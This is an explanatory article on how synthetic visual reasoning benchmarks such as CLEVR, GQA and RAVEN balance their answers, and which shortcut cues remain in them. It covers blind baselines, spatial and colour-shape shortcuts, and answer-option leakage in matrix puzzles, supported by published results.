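Suppose a scene contains, from left to right, a large grey metal cube, a small red rubber cylinder, a small blue metal sphere, a small green rubber cube and a large cyan metal cylinder. The program for "What size is the cube left of the blue sphere?" runs as follows:

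| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the whole scene | All five objects |
| Keep blue objects | Blue sphere |
| Keep spheres | Blue sphere |
| Check that exactly one object remains | Blue sphere |
| Find everything to its left | Grey cube, red cylinder |
| Keep cubes | Grey cube |
| Check that exactly one object remains | Grey cube |
| Look up its size | Large |

The program lists each step of the intended inference, so the designers can test whether a step matters by removing it. Without the "left" step, the program would return two cubes of different sizes, with no way to select one. If the green cube were also large, a model could answer correctly without working out which cube the question refers to. Johnson and colleagues keep such questions because identifying the cube still requires the spatial relation.

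### Choosing the questions

CLEVR has 90 question families. Each has one program with blanks for attributes and relations, and an average of four wordings. For example, the wordings in one family begin "What size is the", "How big is the" or "There is a". The generator picks a wording at random, can leave blanks empty, and sometimes swaps in a synonym, such as "ball" for "sphere". This variety makes a particular phrase less likely to predict the answer, the way "What covers the ground?" does in questions about photographs.

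Some ways of filling the blanks would give away the answer. *CLEVR Question Generation*, the documentation for the released code, gives the example "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" To prevent this, a constraint in the question family keeps the blank for that object's size empty. Another constraint makes the two groups in a comparison differ, which rules out questions such as "Are there an equal number of spheres and balls?"

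Other questions are unsuitable only for particular scenes. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if there are several cubes to the right of the sphere, because it has no single answer. It is degenerate if the scene contains only one cube, because a model can find the cube without using the sphere. The question then appears to require spatial reasoning but only tests whether a model can recognise a cube and its colour. Balancing the answers wouldn't remove this shortcut, because it doesn't depend on a correlation between the answer and anything in the question or image.

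There are too many ways of filling the blanks to try them at random, and most lead to ill-posed or degenerate questions. The family that asks about the size of an object next to another object allows 139,968 combinations, and some families have up to 19 blanks. The generator therefore uses a depth-first search, which fills the blanks in order and abandons a partial question as soon as it cannot lead to a valid one. In a scene without spheres, for example, it skips every question about what is to the right of a sphere. In a scene with six objects, at most 96 of the 324 possible descriptions of the reference object can pick out exactly one object, so the search can discard at least 70% of the combinations before it chooses a relation.

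Justin Johnson, CLEVR's first author, posted a version of the question-generation script on GitHub under the username jcjohnson. The script is less strict about degenerate questions than the paper suggests. In many question families, relations that make no difference can account for up to a tenth of the options it considers. If the script rejected all of them, any mention of "the cube to the right of the sphere" would reveal that the scene contains another cube.

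### Evening out the answers

The last step balances the answers within each family. Balancing them only over the whole dataset would leave many cues in place. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) explains this using VQA, a dataset of human-written questions about photographs. The answer is "yes" for 98% of VQA questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing", so a model could guess well from the opening words even if the two answers were equally common overall. Questions in a CLEVR family share the same structure, so balancing each family makes that structure much less informative about the answer.

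Johnson and colleagues do this by rejection sampling: the generator produces more candidates than it needs and discards some at random so that the rest follow a chosen distribution. Suppose a family yields 700 candidates with the answer "yes" and 300 with the answer "no". Always answering "yes" would score 70%. If the generator keeps every "no" and keeps each "yes" with probability 3/7, about 300 of each remain, and always answering "yes" scores about 50%. To make any number of answers equally common, the probability of keeping a candidate with answer a is

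keep(a) = share of the rarest answer / share of a

In the yes/no example, this discards about 400 of the 1,000 candidates, a small loss because the generator can easily produce more. But if one answer is very rare, the generator has to discard nearly all the candidates with other answers.

The jcjohnson script approximates this procedure by counting the answers it has used. It skips a candidate if its answer's count is more than 1.1 times the second-highest count in the family. In a yes/no family, this keeps the two counts within about 10% of each other. The script also skips an answer whose count exceeds five times the median, or 25 if the median is below five. It resets the counts every 250 scenes.

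These rules have much less effect on counting questions, whose answers range from 0 to 10. An answer of 10 requires a scene with ten objects that all fit the description. Johnson and colleagues therefore push the answers towards a uniform distribution without enforcing it. At the script's default of ten questions per scene, 250 scenes yield 2,500 questions, or about 28 per family, so any one answer is unlikely to reach the limit of 25. The other rule only keeps the most common answer close to the second most common. In one counting family in the released data, the answer is 1 for 2,658 questions, 0 for 2,555 and 2 for 1,911, but 6 for only 17. The three most common answers make up 90% of that family.

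Later benchmarks have had the same difficulty. In *GridVQA-X* (2026), which asks questions about objects on a grid, the answers to existence questions are almost perfectly balanced, but in one group of complex counting questions about sparse grids, 37.2% of the answers are 1. The benchmark in *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) achieves exact balance by drawing the same number of items for each answer, so a question family with a rare answer gets fewer questions.

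### A cue inside a balanced family

Even when a family has equal numbers of each answer, other features of the question can still predict which answer is correct. Suppose the 600 questions left in the yes/no example vary in length:

| | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 200 | 100 |
| Long questions | 100 | 200 |

A model that answers "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones gets 400 of the 600 right, or 67%, without seeing the image. The designers could fix this by balancing each row separately, which would leave 100 questions in each cell. But they would first have to suspect that length was a cue, and each further cue with two values would double the number of cells. Balancing the cues one at a time needs fewer cells, but *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that combinations of cues can still predict the answer.

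CLEVR's existence questions probably contain a length cue. Johnson and colleagues suspect that questions with longer descriptions, such as "large red cube" instead of "red cube", more often have the answer "no". The jcjohnson script suggests a cause. It is designed to consider equal numbers of descriptions that match an object in the scene and descriptions that match none. For the second kind, it picks a random value for each attribute, with "unspecified" as an extra option. Size and material are therefore each specified two-thirds of the time, shape three-quarters and colour eight-ninths, for an average of about three attributes per description. Matching descriptions list some or all of a real object's attributes, with an average of about 2.3 in a scene of six random objects. A longer description is therefore evidence for "no", even if both answers are equally common.

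### What related datasets hold constant

SHAPES, a dataset introduced in *Neural Module Networks* (2015), pairs each of its 244 questions with 64 different pictures, for 15,616 items in total. *Learning to Reason* (2017) describes the pictures as coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, which was meant to stop models from succeeding by guessing the most common answer. The answers are still unbalanced, so always giving the majority answer scores 63.0%. A conventional neural network that received both the picture and the question scored only 65.3%.

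Goyal and colleagues also hold the question constant in VQA v2, their balanced version of VQA, but look for a second image that changes the answer. *Yin and Yang* (2015) describes an earlier version of this idea, in which people edited clipart scenes until the answer to a yes/no question changed. Because photographs are harder to edit, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. A model that relies only on the question gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong.

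Workers could not find a suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, often because the answer rarely varies. Bananas, for example, are nearly always yellow. In about 9% of the pairs they did find, both photographs had the same answer. Together, these problems affect about 29% of the questions, which matches the share that *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) describes as not covered by the method.

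Pairing is also less effective for open questions. If the answers in every pair differ, no single answer can be correct for more than half of a question's images. Half is chance level for a yes/no question, but chance is 12.5% for a question with eight possible colours, and one colour could still be correct half of the time.

Pairing still made a measurable difference. A question-only model trained on the original data scored 48.2% on the original validation set and 41.4% on the balanced one. The best of three models that also used the image fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. After training on the same amount of balanced data, it improved to 56.1% on the balanced set, while the question-only model stayed at about 41%, so the gain probably came from better use of the images.

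Hudson and Manning's dataset, GQA, applies CLEVR's approach to photographs. Its questions are generated from scene graphs based on human annotations, and each has a functional program. Hudson and Manning use the program to assign each question to a broad group, such as colour questions, and to a narrower one, such as questions about the colour of apples. They even out the answers in the broad groups and then in the narrow ones. If they balanced only the broad groups, "yellow" and "red" could be equally common answers overall, but "yellow" could still be the answer to almost every question about the colour of a banana.

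Within each group, the procedure starts with the most common answer and works towards the rarest. At each step, it discards questions until the common answers no longer outnumber the rest by more than a set ratio. It also limits the ratio between each answer and the next most common one, so that their order stays the same. The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers, in which no answer can be more than 1.5 times as common as the next:

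| Colour of the apple | Before | Uniform | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 600 | 40 | 135 |
| Green | 250 | 40 | 90 |
| Yellow | 110 | 40 | 60 |
| Brown | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Questions kept | 1,000 | 160 | 325 |
| Score for always answering "red" | 60% | 25% | 42% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.48 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the answers, where p is each answer's share. In this example, smoothing increases it by 26%.

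Hudson and Manning keep the frequency ranking because they want the dataset to reflect the real world, where red apples are more common than brown ones. They also consider an educated guess legitimate when a model has no other information. They object to test sets whose answer frequencies are deliberately different from those in the training data, because such tests may unfairly penalise a model for learning true facts. Smoothing also discards fewer questions than making the answers uniform, as the table shows. The case for keeping the ranking is much weaker in CLEVR, where the generator sets the frequencies and they don't reflect any real-world facts that a model could learn.

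In the full dataset, balancing increased the entropy of the answers by 72%, compared with 56% for VQA v2. These figures are not directly comparable, because the datasets started with different questions and answer distributions. Always giving the most common answer for the narrow group still scored 31.3% on GQA, and a network that received only the question scored 41.1%. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) uses the remaining imbalance to score models separately on questions with common and rare answers. A model that relies on answer frequency should do noticeably worse on the rare ones.

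*CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reuses CLEVR's scenes for a different task. The model has to mark the objects described by a phrase such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere". In similar benchmarks based on photographs, a model could do much better than chance by picking the most prominent object without using the phrase.

Liu and colleagues also found a shortcut in how the original procedure chose which attributes to mention. It included each of the four with 50% probability, so a description often contained several. If attributes are assigned at random, another object has only about a 21% chance of fitting a description generated this way. A model could therefore often identify the target from its attributes alone, ignoring its relation to other objects.

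To make this less common, their generator counts the objects that fit each possible combination of attributes. It picks one of the distinct counts uniformly at random, then picks a combination with that count. Suppose ten combinations each fit one object and one combination fits all six. Choosing directly among the combinations would produce a specific description ten times as often as the vague one, but the new method makes the two equally likely. Vague descriptions therefore appear more often, so a model more often has to use the spatial relation to find the target.

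## Which shortcuts CLEVR's balancing removed and which it left

Johnson and colleagues tested the balancing with models that received the questions without the images. Any accuracy above chance in these blind baselines must come from the wording, so they measure question-conditional bias, the extent to which a question predicts its own answer. The researchers found little of this bias for most question types. But blind baselines cannot detect shortcuts that use the image, and CLEVR has several.

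### Answering without the image

The simpler of the two blind baselines gives the most common training answer for each type of question, such as counting or reporting a colour. The other is a recurrent network that reads the question word by word, so it can learn from any pattern in the wording.

| Question | Chance | Most common answer for the type | Question-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What size is it? | 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
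| What colour is it? | 12.5% | about 12.5% | about 12.5% |
| What material is it? | 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| What shape is it? | 33.3% | about 33.3% | about 33.3% |
| Do two objects share an attribute? | 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Does such an object exist? | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| How many are there? | 9.1% | 35% | 42% |

For the first five question types, the wording gave no useful information about the answer. Models that received the image also scored about 50% when asked to compare two objects' attributes. One of these models used spatial attention, which lets a network concentrate on part of the image. It reported the attributes of single objects well but could not compare those of two objects, and balancing had left no shortcut it could use instead.

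The existence questions have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so the network's extra ten points must come from differences between questions. Johnson and colleagues suspect that it uses the length cue, since longer descriptions more often mean "no". They attribute its counting score to the uneven distribution of answers, which their rejection sampling could only partly correct. Always giving the most common count scores 35%. The network's further seven points may come from the descriptions, since more specific descriptions usually fit fewer objects.

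The same cue probably affects questions that compare two counts, such as "Are there fewer cubes than red things?" Their answers are balanced, yet the question-only network beat the baseline that uses only the question type. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the length of each description indicates the size of the group it describes. A model that averaged the question's word vectors scored no better than chance, even with the image. This supports their explanation, because averaging mixes the two descriptions and removes the information about which is longer.

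*Aligning Text, Images, and 3D Structure Token-by-Token* (2025) reports two blind baselines for its own set of CLEVR questions, with all question types combined. Picking at random among the possible answers for each question type scored 35.9%, and always picking the one most common in the training data scored 43.0%. Knowing the answer frequencies therefore added about seven points.

### Steps that make no difference

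Johnson and colleagues define a question's size as the number of functions in its program. They expected larger questions to be harder, but accuracy on attribute questions showed no relation to size, because a model can often skip some steps and still get the right answer.

One example scene contains, from front to back, a small brown cube, a grey cylinder and a large brown cube. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" Its program has seven functions: take the scene, keep cylinders, check that exactly one remains, find everything behind it, keep cubes, check that exactly one remains, and look up its colour.

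To find out which steps matter, Johnson and colleagues remove functions from the beginning of the program and apply the rest to the whole scene. A shortened program may no longer identify a single object, so they let each function work on a group of objects and return every value it finds:

| What remains of the question | Objects selected | Colours returned |
|---|---|---|
| The cube behind the cylinder | Large cube | Brown |
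| The cube behind any object | Large cube | Brown |
| The cube | Both cubes | Brown |
| Any object | All three | Brown and grey |

The effective question is the smallest version of the original question that still gives the same answer. Here it is "What color is the cube?", which needs four functions, so the original question's effective size is four instead of seven. Every model made more errors as effective size increased.

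CLEVR's generator keeps this question because the cylinder is needed to identify the right cube, but a model can pick either of the two cubes and still answer correctly.

A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a description fits two objects, and a model ignores the relation and picks one at random. If the attribute in question has n equally likely values, the model's expected accuracy is

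1/2 + 1/(2n)

because it picks the right object half of the time, and the wrong object has the same value with probability 1/n. This gives 56% for colour, 67% for shape and 75% for size or material. The blind baselines score 12.5%, 33.3% and 50% on these questions, so a benchmark can pass a blind test and still reward a model that skips the spatial step.

### Half of the image instead of a second object

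A model can also replace the spatial step with an easier one. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a question asks for the material of the purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. Only one purple cube is in the front half of the image, so a model can look there and report the cube's material without finding the sphere. They call this absolute spatial reasoning because it uses an object's position in the image instead of its position relative to another object.

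To identify questions that can be answered without comparing objects' positions, the CLEVR paper changes what the relation functions do. The modified "left" function ignores the reference object and returns everything in the left half of the image, and the other three directions work the same way. If a question's program still gives the original answer, the question requires only absolute spatial reasoning.

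If two objects have independent positions, the half-image rule is right three times out of four, because "in the left half" agrees with "left of the other object" that often. Let u be the share of positions that lie to the left of the first object. The second object is then to its right with probability 1 − u. When the first object is in the left half, u runs from 0 to 0.5, so this probability averages 75%. The same holds in reverse for the right half.

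The attention model did significantly worse on attribute questions when the questions that the half-image rule answers correctly were left out. Among the remaining questions, no model with access to the image beat the question-only network on counting questions with spatial relations, and none beat the most common answer on existence questions. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned what the spatial relations mean. But some of the drop may have another cause. The rule tends to fail when both objects are in the same half of the image, where they are closer together and may be harder to tell apart.

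Another of their results fits the same explanation. The attention model scored 93% on attribute questions with one spatial relation, but 78% on those with one same-attribute relation, such as "the same size as the metal cube". Johnson and colleagues suggest that the second kind requires the model to remember an attribute while it looks for a match. The model also can't approximate a same-attribute relation by looking in one half of the image, as it can with a spatial relation.

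Position is uneven in another way that cannot be seen from the generator's settings. Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2020) used CLEVR's renderer to build *CURI*, a benchmark in which a model infers a rule from a few example scenes. A rule can refer to an object's colour or shape, or to its position on a scale from 1 to 8 across or down the image. In 990,000 scenes, they found that most attributes were largely uniform but positions clustered towards the centre of the image.

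CLEVR's generator places objects uniformly on a square of ground, but the camera views that square from outside, so few objects appear very close to the camera, at the bottom of the image. A rule about that region will therefore hold in fewer scenes than the same rule about the middle. A designer who checked only the ground coordinates would miss this imbalance.

This unevenness hardly weakens the half-image rule. If a share q of the objects is in the front half of the image, the rule matches the true relation with probability 1/2 + q(1 − q), which is 75% when q is 0.5 and 71% when q is 0.3.

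### Swapping the colours of cubes and cylinders

Ordinary CLEVR scenes have no correlation between colour and shape. To see what models would do with one, Johnson and colleagues created two restricted versions of the dataset, now known as CoGenT, the Compositional Generalization Test:

| | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | Grey, blue, brown or yellow | Red, green, purple or cyan | Any of the eight colours |
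| Condition B | Red, green, purple or cyan | Grey, blue, brown or yellow | Any of the eight colours |

The CLEVR paper trained models on Condition A and tested them on both conditions. Every colour and shape in Condition B also appears in training, but the cubes and cylinders in Condition B have colours that those shapes never had in training.

Balancing the answers does not remove this correlation, because colour can still strongly predict shape when all eight colours are equally common answers and all three shapes are too. If the three shapes are equally common in Condition A, a red object is a cylinder with probability 2/3 and a sphere with probability 1/3. A model that answers shape questions from colour alone can therefore score 67%, twice the chance level. In Condition B the same rule scores zero, because red objects there are cubes or spheres.

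The attention model's accuracy on questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder fell from 85% in Condition A to 51% in Condition B. On questions about the colour of a sphere, each model did about as well in Condition B as in Condition A, so the new images were not harder in general. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned strong biases about which colours each shape can have.

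The attention model's accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell less, from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy did not fall. Because material was independent of colour and shape in Condition A, a model that has seen metal cubes and red metal objects can often recognise the material of a red metal cube without having seen one.

The smaller drop in material accuracy may come from the model selecting the wrong object more often. A wrongly selected object has the right material half of the time, but the right colour only about one time in eight. If these errors explained the whole drop in material accuracy, the model would be selecting the wrong object in about an additional 22% of questions, and its colour accuracy would fall to roughly 69%. The observed 51% suggests that the model also misidentified the colour of objects it had selected correctly.

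*On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (Marois, Jayram and colleagues, 2018) reports errors of both kinds. MAC is a network that answers a question in several steps, moving its attention over the words and the image. When asked for the shape of a grey cylinder, it attended to the correct object and to the word "gray" but answered "cube". Its training data had included grey cubes but no grey cylinders. In the other example, the network was asked for the colour of a small green cube but attended to a nearby grey cylinder.

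Marois and colleagues suggest that the network learned colour better than shape, perhaps because spheres came in every colour. This also fits the tendency of networks trained from scratch to favour colour.

They also collected CoGenT results for other models that do very well on CLEVR. PG+EE and TbD build a separate network for each question from a program, and FiLM uses the question to adjust the layers that process the image. The last two columns give the results after further training on about 30,000 questions from Condition B:

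| Model, trained on A | Test on A | Test on B | A after further training | B after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG+EE | 96.6% | 73.7% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| FiLM | 98.3% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 96.9% |
| TbD | 98.8% | 75.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| MAC | 96.9% | 79.5% | 92.1% | 95.6% |

These scores cover all question types, including many that the new combinations barely affect, so the drops are smaller than the drop for colour questions alone. The original papers probably used different test sets, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

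Further training restored most of the accuracy lost in Condition B, but PG+EE and FiLM then did about as badly in Condition A as they had in B before. They seem to have replaced one colour bias with the other. TbD did well in both conditions, so a network can learn the new combinations without losing the old ones.

Marois and colleagues also tested a simplified MAC network trained on ordinary CLEVR, which contains every combination of shape and colour. It scored 95.5% on Condition A and 95.6% on Condition B, which is good evidence that CLEVR's independent attributes prevent the shortcut and that neither palette is harder. Further training on Condition B alone reduced the scores to 92.1% on A and 93.0% on B, so the model became slightly worse even on scenes with the colour restrictions it had just been trained on.

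### Near-perfect scores and rearranged scenes

The best models soon answered almost every CLEVR question correctly. TbD reached 99.1%, and MDETR, a transformer that also learned from CLEVR's scene descriptions, reached 99.7%. These models cannot be relying mainly on the shortcuts that CLEVR's balancing left, because the half-image rule and the leftover cues in the wording fail on many questions in the ordinary test set. However, a high score does not rule out that a model relies on a correlation that holds throughout the dataset, as the CoGenT results show.

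Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, looked for remaining weaknesses by moving the objects. They trained a second network, the adversary, to rearrange a scene so that the model under test would change its answer. The adversary saw the scene description and the question, but nothing of the tested model except its answers. It could change positions only, and a checking program enforced two conditions:

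1. The question's functional program must give the same answer for the new scene as for the old one.
2. The objects must stay within CLEVR's normal boundaries.

The adversary received its largest reward for turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Mouselinos and colleagues trained it separately on sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 questions, with thirty runs for each size. The table gives the tested models' accuracy afterwards:

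| Questions in the set | MDETR, average | MDETR, worst set | TbD, average | TbD, worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 69.0% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

Mouselinos and colleagues argue that these results cast doubt on whether such models reason without exploiting biases. The drops in accuracy are real failures, since the correct answer never changes. In a small test, people coped with the rearranged scenes, and a separate object detector identified the same attributes before and after the rearrangement. A model that read the scene description instead of the image also fell from 96.8% to 89.3% accuracy on sets of ten, so the errors do not all come from misreading the image.

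The evidence for a shortcut is weaker. An adversary trained on ten questions can search for the few arrangements that cause errors, but on sets of 1,000 the average drop for MDETR was only 1.2 points. An adversary that worked from the image instead of the scene description had almost no effect on MDETR or TbD. The experiment also didn't identify a cue that predicts the wrong answers, and rare mistakes in unusual arrangements would produce the same pattern.

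Mouselinos and colleagues added rearranged scenes to one model's training data, which made the model only slightly more robust and slightly reduced its score on ordinary CLEVR. They also generated every arrangement of two to four objects on a seven-by-seven grid, trained models on part of the set and tested them on the rest. The models needed more training examples as the number of objects and the variety of questions increased. A dataset with balanced attributes and answers may therefore still contain too few arrangements for a model to learn a relation reliably.

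### Attribute combinations in newer models

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies the main idea of CoGenT to newer image networks, testing them on CLEVR with some attribute combinations left out of training. Most networks scored about 100% on familiar combinations, but their scores on new ones varied widely. ResNet-18, a small residual network, averaged 94.3% on the new combinations, while the much larger ResNet-152 averaged 33.3%. Pretraining did not help the three networks that were tested both with and without it.

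ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, averaged 66.67% on the new combinations, with a standard error of 33.33 points. Three runs scoring 100%, 100% and 0% would give exactly these figures. If that is what happened, the same network trained on the same data learned the intended rule in two runs and failed completely in the third, so a single run can be misleading.

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of object properties the training data contained. One of their datasets, in the style of CLEVRTex (a version of CLEVR with detailed textures), has 192 possible combinations of shape, size and material. They reserved 20% of these for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total, always with 40,000 images.

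A transformer trained to answer questions using the output of DINOv2, a widely used pretrained image encoder, scored 85.4% on the reserved combinations with the most varied training data, 70.3% with the middle set and 55.4% with the least varied. Accuracy on familiar combinations rose as the training data became less varied, because there were fewer combinations to learn. The model trained on the least varied data would therefore have scored highest on an ordinary test, despite generalising worst.

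Kapl and colleagues also replaced the image with a correct list of every object's attributes. The transformer scored almost 100% on the held-out combinations when trained on the most varied data, but about 80% at best when trained on the least varied, even though it was nearly perfect on familiar combinations. Better vision alone would not solve the problem, because the part of the system that answers the questions can also come to depend on familiar combinations.

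Variety mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied set as with all 40,000 from the moderately varied set. But models do not always need to train on most of the possible combinations. In Super-CLEVR, which has many more attributes, they handled new combinations about as well as familiar ones until Kapl and colleagues cut the share of combinations used in training to 10% or less. They suggest this is because many of the attributes have little bearing on the questions.

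Experimenters cannot easily run CoGenT on a current vision-language model, because the model's pretraining data may already contain red cubes and grey cylinders. They can still test whether the model assigns attributes to the right objects. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on describing scenes of 8 to 12 rendered objects, and varied how many sets of three objects had overlapping attributes, such as a red cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere. A model that detects only which colours and shapes are present in that set cannot rule out a blue cube.

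Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, summarise the result that descriptions became steadily less accurate as the number of these sets increased. They then measured how much information image encoders contain about which attributes belong together, beyond which attributes are present. For CLEVR scenes, a compressed representation of the whole image contained 61% of this information in DINOv2 and about 68% in two versions of CLIP, another common encoder. The amount fell when they lowered the camera so that objects hid more of each other.

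Much of the loss comes from compressing the image into a single vector. On flat coloured shapes, DINOv2's summary vector contained 42% of the information, while its separate outputs for each image patch contained 94%. Vision-language models generally receive the patch outputs, so the information they need may be available to them. Huang and colleagues note that their method cannot show whether a model uses it.

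Some current models answer basic spatial questions well. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 100% on questions about left, right, above and below in simple synthetic scenes, and 88% on What'sUp, a separate spatial benchmark. Pixtral-12B, a larger model, scored only 55% to 63% on the synthetic scenes.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested models on scenes built from coloured blocks and found them particularly weak at counting the blocks of each colour. Even when the counts were exactly right, the models' accuracy on related questions was 40.8% when they answered from the image, compared with 99.4% when they received those counts as text. Fine-tuning improved the counting but did not ensure that the models' related judgements were consistent with their counts.

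Researchers still use blind baselines to check that such scores depend on the image. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting tangled loops and matching silhouettes. In July 2026, the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems, while people averaged 96.1%. Without the image, GPT-5.5 solved 2. The questions alone therefore reveal few answers, but with so few correct answers, the comparison cannot show how the model solved the problems it got right only with the image.

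## Answer options that reveal the answer in matrix puzzles

Unlike a CLEVR question without its picture, a multiple-choice puzzle with its matrix hidden still leaves a model with a set of options that includes the correct answer. The way the designers made the wrong options can reveal which option is correct. In *Convergence principles*, White and Zammarelli (1981) described this problem in human intelligence tests. They proposed three rules for working out the correct answer from the options alone and applied them to two tests.

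The best-known case in machine learning is RAVEN, a dataset of 70,000 generated puzzles that Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019. It is modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. Each puzzle is a 3 by 3 matrix of panels with the last one missing, and the solver has to choose the missing panel from eight options. Each attribute follows a rule along the rows. For example, the shapes in a row might get steadily darker, or every row might contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon in some order. A puzzle has 6.3 rules on average. The solver is meant to find the rule for each attribute, work out the missing panel and look for it among the options.

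### A vote among the options

Suppose the missing panel is a large dark pentagon. RAVEN's generator makes each wrong option by changing a single attribute of the right answer, as Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020), in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, explain. The options might then be:

| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Triangle | Large | Dark |
| B | Pentagon | Small | Dark |
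| C | Pentagon | Large | White |
| D | Pentagon | Large | Dark |
| E | Circle | Large | Dark |
| F | Pentagon | Large | Light |
| G | Pentagon | Medium | Dark |
| H | Pentagon | Large | Grey |

Of the eight answer options, six show a pentagon, six show a large shape and five show a dark one. Only D has all three of these common values, and D is the right answer. A solver can find it by counting, without seeing the matrix or knowing the rules. Comparing whole options also works, because D differs from each of the other seven in only one attribute, and no other option is that close to more than three.

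The vote works as long as the generator spreads its changes over the attributes. Benny and colleagues point out that adding options, which should make guessing harder, makes this problem worse.

Hiding the matrix and giving a model only the eight options tests whether they reveal the answer. If they don't, the model should score about 12.5%, the rate for guessing. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this test on PGM, an earlier set of matrix puzzles. A residual network trained on the options alone scored 22.4%, so PGM's options gave away a little information about the answer. RAVEN's designers released it without such a test, and when Benny and colleagues ran one, a residual network scored 80.2%. According to *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020), Sheng Hu and colleagues found a rule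 that predicts RAVEN's answers perfectly from the options.

Wrong options should resemble the right one, because otherwise a solver can rule them out with only part of the reasoning. Benny and colleagues illustrate this with a question about when and where the Declaration of the Rights of Man first appeared. If the options are August 1789 in France, November 1784 in Italy, December 1780 in Brazil and February 1782 in Japan, knowing the country is enough. When they gave RAVEN randomly chosen wrong options with the same layout as the right one, they removed one shortcut but made much of the reasoning unnecessary. Accuracy with the matrix hidden fell to 13.1%, but a network that saw the matrix and scored each option separately solved 82.9% of the puzzles, up from 40.4% on the original.

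### Splitting the options four against four

Hu and colleagues' solution was Balanced-RAVEN, which later work usually calls I-RAVEN. For each puzzle, the generator picks three attribute changes and creates an answer option for every combination of them. In the example, the changes might be from pentagon to circle, from large to small and from dark to light. Making or not making each change gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options, from the large dark pentagon to the small light circle.

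Of the eight options, four now show a pentagon and four a circle, four are large and four small, and four are dark and four light. The vote ties on every attribute, so a solver that relies on it must guess among all eight and scores 12.5%.

Comparing whole options doesn't help either. Every option has three others that differ from it in one attribute, three that differ in two and one that differs in all three, so none is more central than the rest. A cue could survive only in the values themselves, for example if dark shapes were more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Tests with the matrix hidden suggest that very little of this cue remains. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) lists results for two networks that saw only the options. A residual network scored 71.9% on RAVEN and 12.2% on the balanced version, while CoPINet, a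 network designed for matrix puzzles, scored 94.2% and 14.2%.

Benny and colleagues repaired RAVEN differently. Their generator starts with the right answer, then makes each new option by picking any existing one and changing one attribute. On the resulting dataset, RAVEN-FAIR, a network that saw only the options scored 17.2%, still a little above chance. A likely reason is that the right answer is available from the start and so has more chances to be picked. If the generator picks evenly among the existing options, the right answer is directly linked to an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7 ≈ 2.6 others, meaning that one was made from the other, compared with 1.75 when averaged over all the options.

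The original design is still in use. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) presents matrix puzzles with five options, where each wrong option differs from the right one in the shape, colour, rotation or number of objects. Medeiros intends these small differences to prevent shortcuts. But if each of the four attributes changes once, every correct value appears in four of the five options, so choosing the most common value of each attribute always gives the right answer. The benchmark also has a version in which the model must draw the missing panel, so there are no options to compare.

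### The same models before and after the repair

Wu and colleagues give scores on both versions of RAVEN for several networks, including their own, the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL). Some of these networks receive all eight options together, while others score them one at a time:

| Model | Options | RAVEN | Balanced-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Together | 13.1% | 18.9% |
| WReN | One at a time | 14.7% | 23.8% |
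| ResNet-18 | Together | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| LEN | Together | 72.9% | 39.0% |
| CoPINet | Together | 91.4% | 46.3% |
| SCL | One at a time | 91.6% | 95.0% |

CoPINet scored above the human average of 84.4% on RAVEN, but it did not need the matrix to do so. When Wu and colleagues hid the matrix, it scored 95.0%. On Balanced-RAVEN, it lost about half of its accuracy. SCL's score on RAVEN was within 0.2 points of CoPINet's, but it fell to 12.2% with the matrix hidden. SCL did slightly better on Balanced-RAVEN than on RAVEN, which put it 48.7 points ahead of CoPINet.

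The repair also erased LEN's lead of almost 20 points over ResNet-18. On the balanced data, Wu and colleagues report LEN slightly behind, but Małkiński and Mańdziuk list 41.4% for it, which would put it slightly ahead. The gap between the two networks' RAVEN scores therefore mostly reflected how well each used the flaw.

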